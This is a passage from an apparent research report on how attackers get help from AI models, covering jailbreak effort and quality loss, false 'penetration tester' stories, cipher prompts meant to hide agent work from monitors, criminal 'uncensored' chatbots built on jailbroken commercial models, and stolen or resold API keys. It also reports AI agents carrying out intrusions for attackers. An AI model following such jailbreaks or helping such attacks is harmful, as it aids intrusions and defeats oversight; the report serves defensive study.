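Talos claims that state-sponsored groups moved to self-hosted models after bans. If this is true, enforcement pushes the most dangerous attackers to where developers can't see them. Developers can't test the claim with their own records, because a banned group that disappears from them may have moved to an open model, opened a new account, gone to a competitor or stopped using AI.

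Talos's chat logs don't supply the missing evidence, because the Telegram operator moved because of a refusal, not a ban, and seems to have been an ordinary criminal. OpenAI's case of the user linked to Chinese law enforcement comes closer, since teams in the same province had tried local models. But those trials began before the user lost access to ChatGPT, because the user described them in documents that they asked ChatGPT to edit.

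Other attackers have prepared to stay on the same service. PROMPTSPY's operators can send an infected phone a new Gemini key without reinstalling the malware, so they can keep using Gemini if Google cancels the old key. Google has since shut down the accounts and other assets it linked to PROMPTSPY.

Many state-backed groups were still using commercial models in 2026, so there has been no general move away from them. SecurityWeek reports that the Chinese group APT24 used Gemini at every stage from gathering intelligence to spreading propaganda, and that the Iranian group APT42 used it to research targets. Some state groups may well have switched to running models on their own machines, and outsiders would see little of those that succeeded.

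### What data would settle the matter

A convincing study would start from attacks rather than from user accounts. Researchers could randomly sample attacks from records that no AI company had compiled, such as cyber insurance claims or the breach notices that many governments require. They would then try to find out which models each attacker used and for what.

Incident responders couldn't identify the models attackers use on their own, because victims' computers rarely show which model was involved. They could pass the attacker's internet addresses, malware and other traces to every large developer, and each developer could search its records, including those of accounts it had never banned. Google, for example, concluded that Gemini probably didn't write the two-factor exploit. If the other developers also checked whether their models wrote it, they could rule out most of the hosted models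 or find the right one.

The researchers would also need more than two categories. An attacker might use a closed model through their own account, a stolen account or a reseller. They might run an open model on a hosting service or on their own machine, with its refusals intact or removed. Only an open model with its refusals removed, running on the attacker's own machine, fully matches the claim that attackers have helpful-only models. Many attackers use several models, so researchers should record which one the attacker used at each stage of an attack.

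Researchers couldn't identify the model used in every attack, and this would limit their estimates more than sample size would. If they could, a random sample of about 400 attacks would estimate the share that used hosted models to within five percentage points. But suppose they traced 45% of the attacks to hosted models and 15% to private ones, and learned nothing about the other 40%. The true share for hosted models could then be anywhere from 45% to 85%, even with a sample ten times as large.

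Many of the unidentified attacks would probably come from people who run private models, since no developer could recognise those attacks. Servers that police seize from attackers would help fill this gap, because investigators can search them for downloaded models and for keys to commercial services. The sample would still leave out break-ins that victims never discovered, and spies are better than most attackers at avoiding detection.

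## How much help a jailbroken production model gives

If a hosted model refuses an attacker's requests, the attacker can try to jailbreak it. A jailbreak that worked on every request, didn't make the answers worse and never stopped working would amount to a helpful-only model. How close a real jailbreak comes depends on how long it takes to find, how many kinds of request it unlocks, how much of the answer quality it preserves and how long it works before the provider patches it or bans the attacker. The formula for effective access includes breadth (p) and quality (q), but not the time it takes to find a jailbreak or how long the jailbreak lasts.

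### How long a jailbreak takes to find

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a red team that simulates attacks on them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the team's leader, Davies (2025), reported that it had broken the safeguards of every model it tested, but that the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which is probably the same comparison. Davies attributes the increase to developers' spending on safeguards. More capable models were hardly more resistant, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

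Jailbreaking OpenAI's models has taken a similar amount of time. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story, reports that the team got hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT in about six hours. A spy agency could easily spend six hours on a jailbreak it then used for months. But the institute's testers are specialists, and getting hacking tips is easier than getting a working exploit.

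Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, seems to have been much harder to break. SC Media reports that a public bounty for jailbreaks drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found two jailbreaks, each for one task. That is about 500 hours per jailbreak, or three months of full-time work, though the participants' skill probably varied and a team of experts might need far less time.

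Anthropic also runs an automated test in which a helpful-only language model plays the attacker. Anthropic gives the attacker 400 calls to the target model, tells it when a filter has blocked it, and lets it return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Each task has a goal that software can check, such as encrypting a victim's files. According to SC Media, the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic ones in its production system.

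The test gives the attacker a strong helpful-only model, which a real attacker may not have. But a real attacker can make more than 400 calls, and a skilled person may think of approaches that the automated attacker doesn't. The 5.4% figure is therefore more useful for comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 than for predicting how often criminals will succeed.

### How much one jailbreak unlocks

Only a very broad jailbreak resembles a helpful-only model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, from narrow ones, which unlock only one. Many jailbreaks achieve even less, because Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless. A user who gets slightly past the filter may reach only this "safety margin" and get something that was never dangerous.

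The filters' safety margin means they also block some honest users. At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer purely defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5, a regular model with looser filters.

By the end of June, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 to Anthropic. In September Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. The September statement is weaker than it sounds. Under the severity scale that Anthropic has drafted with other companies, a jailbreak's score depends on four things:

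- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

A universal jailbreak that took months of specialist work, and that its discoverer kept secret, would score zero on the last of these. So it might not count as critical, even though it would be very valuable to whoever had it.

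The scale also measures a jailbreak against whatever else is available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been serious just before the flaw became public in December 2021, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Models older than Fable 5 have a known universal jailbreak. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated attack that searches for text which makes a filter misjudge the request. The researchers, all at Anthropic, used it with 25 harmful biology prompts on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past Anthropic's latest biology filter. Most of the 27 other jailbreaks in the study almost never got past it.

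### How much quality survives

It is hard to measure how much worse a jailbroken model's answers are, because few people can grade instructions for a weapon. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

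T = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

A₀ is the model's accuracy before anyone taught it to refuse. A₁ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers, so refusals don't count against it. The surviving quality, q, is 1 − T.

Of the eight kinds of jailbreak the researchers tested, some barely reduced accuracy, while one cut accuracy in mathematics by 92%. How often a jailbreak got an answer did not predict whether the answer was right. To trigger Claude 3.5 Haiku's own refusals, the researchers rewrote math problems to be about bombs or drugs. Some jailbreaks then got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with similar problems about unicorns and magic potions.

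The wrong answers could look convincing. In one example, the jailbroken model gave detailed working but answered 7 kilograms instead of the correct 20. An expert would probably catch a similar mistake in an exploit or a laboratory protocol, but a beginner might not.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement on stronger models, with 28 jailbreaks that came mostly from bounty hunters and professional red teams. They asked harmless questions from five science tests. They tried each jailbreak with ten styles of prompt and kept the best score, because a determined attacker would experiment with the wording. The table gives the average accuracy for the weakest and the strongest model, before and after jailbreaking.

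| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| Practical virology | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| Planning DNA cloning | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |
| **Average share of accuracy lost** | **33.1%** | **7.7%** |

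Nearly two-thirds of Opus 4.6's loss comes from the cloning test, which requires several steps of reasoning. The model lost about 3.5% on average on the other four tests.

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost as much as smaller ones, which seems to contradict this. The difference is probably due to the kinds of jailbreak each study used. In some of the most damaging attacks of 2025, a second model rewrote the question and could lose or distort information that no model could recover. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in the newer study put the question into a cipher, and stronger models are better at deciphering it.

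The 7.7% is an average over jailbreaks that mostly no longer get past Anthropic's filters, but an attacker cares about the ones that still do. Some complicated ciphers often got through, but they reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. The automated attack got through almost every time and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model less useful.

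Jailbreaks may reduce an agent's performance much more. Zhu and colleagues tested nine jailbreaks on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 that had to complete biology research tasks using tools and other agents. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks cut that score by 40% on average, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. Five of them used ciphers, and for these the researchers told the agent to work in cipher throughout so that a monitor would not understand what it was doing. The agent reverted to plain language in a quarter to three-quarters of its turns.

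An attacker could probably reduce the loss by adapting the jailbreaks better to agents. But a real monitor could have read the slips and stopped the work, and the 40% doesn't include that risk. This will be more of an obstacle for hackers than for people who only want a question answered, since most of the malicious accounts in Anthropic's study misused its coding agent.

### How long a jailbreak lasts

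The best-documented case is the jailbreak behind the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the order barred only foreigners from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately.

The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day, that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. It later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5,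 could write the same demonstration.

A senior administration official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release and mentioned talks about fixing the vulnerabilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Both sides therefore connect the order to weaknesses in the model's safeguards, but they disagree about how serious these were. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

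Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and had its new filter ready by 30 June, so the jailbreak worked for three weeks at most, and for most of that time nobody could use the model. The new filter also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

Few jailbreaks will get as much attention as Amazon's findings, which reached the government and Anthropic. A criminal would keep a good jailbreak secret, so Anthropic would have to discover it from the traffic. This is one reason it requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days. Someone who used a jailbreak on thousands of requests would leave many traces, but someone who needed it for a single exploit might finish before anybody noticed. Anthropic now takes reports of Fable jailbreaks through a programme for security researchers and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

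### The stories attackers tell

In the cases that developers have published, attackers often told the model a false but ordinary story about who they were, which is much simpler than encoding their requests.

The most serious example is GTG-1002, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic reported that the operators told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company, and split the attack into small tasks that looked routine. The group broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. It is the only actor that Guru and colleagues mention as reaching their maximum risk score of 100.

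GTG-1002 ran Claude Code on an operating system made for penetration testers and connected it to open-source testing tools. Claude carried out large parts of the attack by itself, from scouting the targets to extracting the data, choosing its next steps as it went. The set-up fitted the group's story, because a real testing company might use the same tools in the same order. The group used 30 techniques from the standard catalogue of attackers' methods, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's success to how it linked the steps together.

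Google has seen the same approach with Gemini. The state-linked group UNC2814 told the model to act as a senior security auditor or a code expert, then asked for help finding flaws in routers and file-transfer software. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls this "persona-driven jailbreaking". The PROMPTSPY malware also assigns Gemini a harmless role before prompting it for where to tap on the victim's phone.

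It isn't clear that these stories were always necessary. Google doesn't report whether Gemini would have refused UNC2814 without one, and some attackers ask for help without using one. The North Korean group APT45 sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts asking it to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them.

Models also react differently to claims of authorisation. In the study of student defenders, the older models refused more often when a user claimed to have permission. Anthropic's tests found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not check. An attacker can therefore try a false claim on several models, and it may work on one even if it makes another more likely to refuse.

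Pretending to be a penetration tester probably makes a model's answers only slightly worse. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy more when they added more text to a request. A short claim about one's job adds very little text. The role-play jailbreaks they tested reduced accuracy by less than 10% on every model stronger than Haiku 4.5. The answers also come in plain language, so the attacker can use them immediately.

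### Why dual-use requests pass

A dual-use request looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender, so a filter that checks only the request must allow both or block both. Anthropic writes that the context distinguishes them, specifically who is doing the work and with whose permission. The company sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's filters are meant to do |
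|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding malware, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving through a network | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share for safety |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, incident response, taking malware apart | Allow |

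The second row shows why a false story works on some models but not others. A model that helps penetration testers will also help anyone who convincingly claims to be one. Fable 5's filters are meant to block penetration testing no matter who asks, so making that claim does not help an attacker.

Some work in the prohibited group is dual-use. For example, defenders regularly practise evading security products, but Anthropic blocks help with this because attackers gain much more from it. The cyber filters aren't designed to catch fraud that involves no hacking.

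Developers also change what they block in response to complaints. According to Anthropic, the June jailbreak consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Since September, Fable 5.1 has let every customer look for flaws in source code, so part of what the jailbreak unlocked is now an ordinary feature, though writing exploits remains blocked.

Anthropic still blocks searching for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually sell software, because attackers are more likely than defenders to have only that version. This gives a software maker's staff an advantage over outsiders. The advantage is much smaller for open-source software, because attackers can read the source code as easily as defenders can.

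### Why biology is different

Biology requests can be equally ambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Someone planning to harm people could describe their work as drug research, just as a hacker can claim to be an auditor.

Developers have nevertheless been stricter with biology. Fable 5 launched with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. In August a retrained filter cut the number of biology requests that Fable passed to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mostly by allowing everyday questions about health and education. The filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design as subjects, so a false story is of little use for getting past it.

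Anthropic's reason is that misuse could be catastrophic and that Fable 5 could give a malicious person abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Such strict filters are probably also easier to tolerate in biology because they interrupt fewer people. Programmers constantly ask for help with debugging, networks and server settings, which all border on security, while far fewer customers ask how to work with viruses. But a broad block on biology research makes the model nearly useless for the people it does affect.

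The extra effort shows in how long a jailbreak takes. Davies reported that the UK red team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on dangerous biology, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests, so no single figure can describe how hard that model is to jailbreak. The automated attack that Zhu and colleagues tested worked against biology filters, so even strict filters can be broken.

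### How close a jailbreak comes to helpful-only

For dual-use hacking, a skilled attacker using a regular production model probably gets most of the help a helpful-only version would give. A false story takes minutes to write and, judging by the figures for role-play, answers to single questions keep more than nine-tenths of their quality. The estimate is less certain for long agent jobs. If the 40% average loss in the biology experiment carried over to hacking, the attacker would keep about 60%, but GTG-1002 made substantial progress with a false story that required no cipher.

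A jailbreak gives very little help with work that the filters on the strongest models target. A helpful-only version of Fable 5 could presumably complete nearly all of the simple tasks in Anthropic's automated test, whereas the attacker completed about one in twenty. An attacker with the skill and patience to find a universal jailbreak might do far better, as the results on the older models show. Only a few groups are likely to have both, and they would need to find a new jailbreak whenever Anthropic discovered and blocked the old one.

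Most attackers would therefore do better with a weaker model. The automated attacker succeeded about ten times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5, so a jailbroken Fable 5 would have to be more than ten times as useful to be worth the same effort. It might be that useful for writing difficult exploits, because Opus 4.8 is far behind the unrestricted model there, but it almost certainly isn't for routine malware or phishing.

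Beginners get the least from jailbreaks. Someone who knows little about hacking would gain a great deal from a model that didn't refuse, but finding a jailbreak takes a separate skill, and beginners are the least likely to notice a jailbroken model's mistakes. A beginner with money can pay someone else to find a jailbreak.

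## What criminals get when they buy "uncensored" AI or stolen access

Criminal sellers cater to people who can't or won't jailbreak a model themselves. Some offer cheap or anonymous access to ordinary commercial models, often through stolen accounts. Others sell subscriptions to chatbots that supposedly refuse nothing, which would give anyone a helpful-only model for a few dollars a month if the adverts were accurate. Researchers who looked inside these chatbots have usually found a well-known model, and some researchers paid and received nothing.

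### WormGPT and its rivals in 2023

WormGPT, the best known of the early services, went on sale on an underground forum in June 2023. Simonovich (2025) reports in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* that it ran on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. A subscription cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000. GPT-J came out before developers routinely trained models to refuse harmful requests, so WormGPT's makers had little refusal training to remove. The model was also much weaker than ChatGPT was at the time.

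In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied 14 services on sale that year and obtained nine, two as free samples and seven by paying. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites promised to email access automatically, but never received it, and they couldn't test WormGPT at all. Other customers complained on forums that they too had paid and received nothing.

Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments, totaling $28,325, made to WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Simonovich writes that WormGPT shut down on 8 August, after a journalist identified its creator, so some customers may have paid for a service that no longer existed.

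Lin and colleagues sent the same requests for malicious code, three times each, to the nine services they had obtained. They also identified the model behind seven of the services.

| Service | Price | Model | Answers containing code | Answers with code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 78% | 67% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 100% | 65% |
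| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 100% | 57% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 89% | 52% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts only | 52% | 29% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 35% | 22% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Stripped version of Llama 2 | 90% | 21% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts only | 24% | 11% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 14% | 5% |

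Six of the seven identified models belonged to OpenAI. Of the three services that used GPT-3.5, one produced usable code 13 times as often as another, presumably because its jailbreak worked better. Price did not predict quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did much worse than Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

FreedomGPT was the only one of the seven to run on a stripped model. It nearly always wrote code when asked, but most of the code didn't compile, so errors limited the effective access it gave far more than refusals did.

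Lin and colleagues class the two Davinci models as uncensored because OpenAI had not trained them, unlike GPT-3.5, to avoid harmful content. The three services built on these ordinary OpenAI products may therefore have come closer to helpful-only than most of what criminals have bought since. OpenAI retired both models in January 2024, and all three services stopped working.

None of the services was much use for serious hacking. Of the 50 exploits they wrote for two known flaws in an open-source program, 22 compiled and none worked. Volunteers recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of older phishing emails written without AI. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are weak evidence about the quality of today's services.

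### New models under the WormGPT name

Other sellers took over the WormGPT name after the original closed. Simonovich, of the security company Cato Networks, got access to two versions sold on BreachForums, another underground forum. A seller called xzin0vich had posted one in October 2024, and a seller called keanu had posted the other in February 2025. Customers used both through a Telegram chatbot.

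Simonovich gives no price for either version. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that such services typically charge €60 to €100 a month, the same as the original.

Both versions wrote a phishing email and a script to steal passwords from a Windows 11 computer. Simonovich then used his own jailbreaks to make them reveal the hidden instructions their sellers had written. Keanu's version ran on Grok, xAI's model, with instructions to ignore Grok's guardrails. Xzin0vich's version had instructions not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model", which suggests it ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. It also gave technical details about itself that match Mixtral's design, but chatbots are often wrong about their own design, so the instructions are better evidence.

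Simonovich told The Record that xAI could in theory recognise the seller's instructions and cut off access, though the seller might then return with new instructions. Mistral can't do the same to customers of the other version, because anyone can run Mixtral on their own machines.

Xzin0vich's Telegram channel had about 7,500 members, which is a sign of interest. But many may never have paid, and some were probably researchers and journalists.

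Sellers were still using the same method in 2026. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes Kriminal.ai, a chatbot that promises criminals "no filters, no guardrails". It operates on the open web, appears in Google search results, and publishes prices for five tiers. The security company ThreatDown found that Kriminal was reselling jailbroken access to Grok.

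### Xanthorox

Xanthorox cost more than any of the services in the 2023 study. After its developer began advertising it openly on criminal forums in February 2025, the web version cost $300 a month, and a package with extra features and support cost $2,500 a year. The developer claimed to have built the models and to run them on private servers, without help from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

*The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, by Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, describes their tests of Xanthorox for the security company Trend Micro. On request, Xanthorox wrote a program for running concealed malicious code and another for disguising scripts. The testers judged both effective, and the code came with clear comments and instructions.

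Xanthorox was much less useful for planning an attack. Its internet access didn't work, so it couldn't research a target. It didn't know about fairly recent software flaws and offered no help in exploiting them. Its terms of service banned phishing sites, and the owner threatened to close the account of anyone who made one. The testers didn't try to make one, so it is unknown whether Xanthorox would have refused.

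The hidden instructions indicated that Xanthorox relied on a model with built-in restrictions. They told the model to disregard any guidelines or moral limits, which a developer with a purpose-built criminal model would not need to do. When the testers asked which model it was, the reply was Google's Gemini Pro, and Google confirmed to them that Xanthorox had been accessing its models. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the service combined several commercial AI products, including Gemini, with open-source software. Google disabled all the accounts and projects it could link to Xanthorox.

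Customers who paid for privacy had therefore been sending their requests to Google. This may also explain why the product was so limited. Sancho and colleagues suggest that the developer had to restrict what customers could do because visits to criminal websites or large downloads of data might have alerted Google. Anyone who resells a jailbroken model has this problem, since one reckless customer can get the seller's account closed and end the service for everyone.

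Google's findings confirm that Xanthorox was a working service, but neither investigation connects it to a particular attack or counts its customers.

### Luciferus and other services in 2026

Luciferus is the service most likely to actually sell a model without refusals. A seller advertised it on the Exploit forum in August 2026 as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Sophos' *Devil’s advocate?* examines the service, and *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) summarises the findings.

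The forum advert listed three tiers at $35, $55 and $75 a month, with names such as "Prince of Darkness". The service's website listed Junior, Middle and Pro tiers at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Sophos, a security company, noted the mismatch but couldn't explain it.

The seller of Luciferus claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos couldn't verify this and suspects, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. If so, no AI developer could see customers' requests or shut the service down by closing an account. Buyers would be paying mainly for convenience, since they could download a model with its safeguards removed for free.

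Sophos asked Luciferus's cheapest tier for a simple program that gives an intruder remote control of a computer. Luciferus answered this blunt request by explaining in Russian how such malware works and supplying the source code. The researchers didn't run the code, so they didn't establish whether it works. The service's advert is also not evidence that anyone uses it.

Some rivals cost even less. *ChatGPT для плохих парней* ("ChatGPT for bad guys") (Antipov, 2026) gives the price of MessiahGPT as $8 a month, which almost any beginner could afford. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) reports the security company Trellix's account of how MessiahGPT's sellers market it to criminals, but the advertised features are only the sellers' promises.

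On 1 December 2026 the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that dark-web sellers were passing off ordinary models as special hacking AI. Experts it consulted said buyers were overpaying for normal, safe models. These buyers may have been worse off than Xanthorox's customers, who got a jailbreak with their commercial model.

### What a stolen key gets past

A business's software connects to an AI model with a key, which the AI company also uses to determine whom to bill. According to Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, a stolen key gives the thief something to resell, computing power at the owner's expense, and cover, because the thief's activity appears to come from the owner.

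A stolen key weakens safeguards based on the user's identity but has little effect on those based on the content of the request.

| Safeguard | Effect of using a stolen key |
|---|---|
| Trained refusals | None; the model is the same |
| Classifiers | None, unless the owner has vetted access with looser filters |
| Account monitoring | Weaker, because the attacker's requests mix with the owner's |
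| Bans | The owner loses access, and the attacker moves to another key |
| Identity checks | None apply to the thief if the owner has already passed them |

A thief with an ordinary customer's key still has to get around the model's refusals by rewording requests, splitting them up or telling it a false story. In the formula for effective access, the key does not change the chance of an answer or its quality. But a ban matters less to the thief, who can therefore try things that would be reckless on a personal account.

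### Attackers who used other people's keys

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029 ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The campaign targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, as well as their software suppliers. The hacktivist built a scanner to find keys that businesses had accidentally left in publicly available software packages. Another tool switched between the keys so that the attack traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

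This one hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. With Claude's help, the hacktivist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used system for running websites, and used it successfully on at least four sites. The hacktivist's AI agents took about 140,000 records from another target, and these included people's political opinions. The hacktivist then combined stolen data with older leaks in a dark-web search engine, where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

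The attacker used ordinary Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests the models refused, but the refusals didn't prevent a serious attack. The stolen keys provided free computing power and anonymity, but the hacking ability came from the models and the person directing them.

Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, found victims' AI keys during several break-ins and switched to using them for their own work. They used one key for about three weeks, and with it they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity service and continued an attack on a nonprofit. One affiliate also used it to keep developing an online shop for stolen payment cards.

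This affiliate used ten rented machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys and passwords that developers had left in the code. Those that worked went straight to a Telegram group. AI keys were only one of more than 100 kinds of source in the collection, so stealing them added little to the cost of an existing criminal business.

GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model, had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies. In one case, the criminal stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The criminal then targeted an AI vendor by planting malicious instructions in its automated system for evaluating models. This gave the criminal the vendor's keys to several AI providers, and the criminal's attack software automatically switched to using them.

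Even these stolen keys did not give access to the unreleased model. A customer's key normally gives access only to what that customer may use, and Anthropic says the criminal never got into its own systems. An attacker can therefore steal plenty of ordinary production access without getting any closer to a helpful-only version. Anthropic describes no case in which an attacker obtained a vetted security team's key.

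### Resellers who cheat their customers

Stolen keys often end up with resellers, who offer discounted access and replace each key when it runs out. Buyers can't easily check which model they are using.

One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, GTG-50021, sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' own Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

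In a similar scheme, criminals set up websites that offered discounts on several leading models and persuaded visitors to install fake versions of tools such as Claude Code. The malware collected every login on the visitor's device. If the visitor noticed and reset an account, the malware took the new login too.

Unofficial resellers also serve people who aren't criminals, especially researchers in countries where the official services are unavailable. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such resellers that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three popular resellers by comparing the answers with those of the official models. Eleven failed the identity check, and another three differed substantially from the advertised model.

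On a test of medical knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's official service and about 37% through all three resellers. The resellers' scores for harmful answers ranged from slightly below the official model's to nearly twice as high. A criminal might welcome a substitute that refuses less, but couldn't count on getting one and would probably get lower quality.

Zhang and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the three resellers they tested, and criminals may buy from different ones. But criminals have little reason to expect more honest treatment from a seller of stolen keys. Fifteen of the 17 resellers in the study belonged to individuals who gave no clear identity, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

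Resellers also get robbed. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, attackers regularly steal keys from One API and New API, open-source programs for managing access to many models. Eleven of the 17 resellers ran on such software. A key may therefore pass through several thieves who each use up some of its allowance, and the last buyer may get very little use from it before it stops working.

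### Anonymous accounts in bulk

Attackers can also get anonymous access without stealing anyone's key. A growing set of tools can register accounts automatically, as Google Threat Intelligence Group described in May 2026, and can also pool the accounts and hide who is using them. Attackers can use free trials to cover some of the cost.

Google's two main examples are groups linked to China. UNC6201 tried to use a public script meant to register premium accounts, pass the sign-up checks and cancel the accounts immediately. UNC5673, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used relay software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Anyone could download either tool, so neither group needed a criminal supplier.

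Google writes that attackers use these tools to get around both safety guardrails and billing limits. Pooling access makes account monitoring less effective, especially when the pool covers three companies and each sees only part of the job, but it does not make a model more willing to answer a given request.

For an organised group, this may be a better deal than an "uncensored" subscription. The group gets current premium models, loses little when a company bans an account, and doesn't have to trust a seller with its plans. But its members still have to know how to phrase their requests.

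### How buyers fared

Investigators have named a likely underlying model for 13 of the chatbots described here. Nine ran at least partly on commercial models from OpenAI, xAI or Google. Four ran on open models: the original WormGPT, FreedomGPT, the Mixtral version of WormGPT and, if Sophos is right, Luciferus. Researchers tend to examine services that attract attention, so these proportions may not hold for the whole market. But they make it unlikely that many sellers have trained their own powerful criminal model.

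Buyers often got a model that complied with simple malicious requests. Xanthorox, Luciferus and the two WormGPT versions all produced malicious code when researchers asked for it directly. But these were small tests of routine tasks, and nobody has published a systematic measure of how often the newer services refuse. Lin and colleagues measured performance across many requests in 2023, and five of the nine services produced working code less than a third of the time.

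"Uncensored" chatbots fall much further short of a developer's helpful-only model on hard tasks than on easy ones. No published test shows one of them finding a new flaw or carrying out an intrusion, but GTG-50029 did both with ordinary Claude models.

How often sellers cheat their customers depends on what counts as cheating. In the only study with a usable count, three in ten payments bought nothing. Many more sellers misrepresented which model they were selling, but a buyer who wanted a phishing email may not have cared whether it came from Grok or another model. False promises of privacy are more serious, because a company that works with the police can end up with records of the criminal's requests.

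Some criminals have noticed that the adverts are unreliable. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that forum members remain divided over AI's value, and that many claims about using it to build malware are unconfirmed. The most likely customers for an "uncensored" chatbot are beginners, who may not notice when its code doesn't work.

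## Whether open-weight models with refusals removed are good enough for attackers

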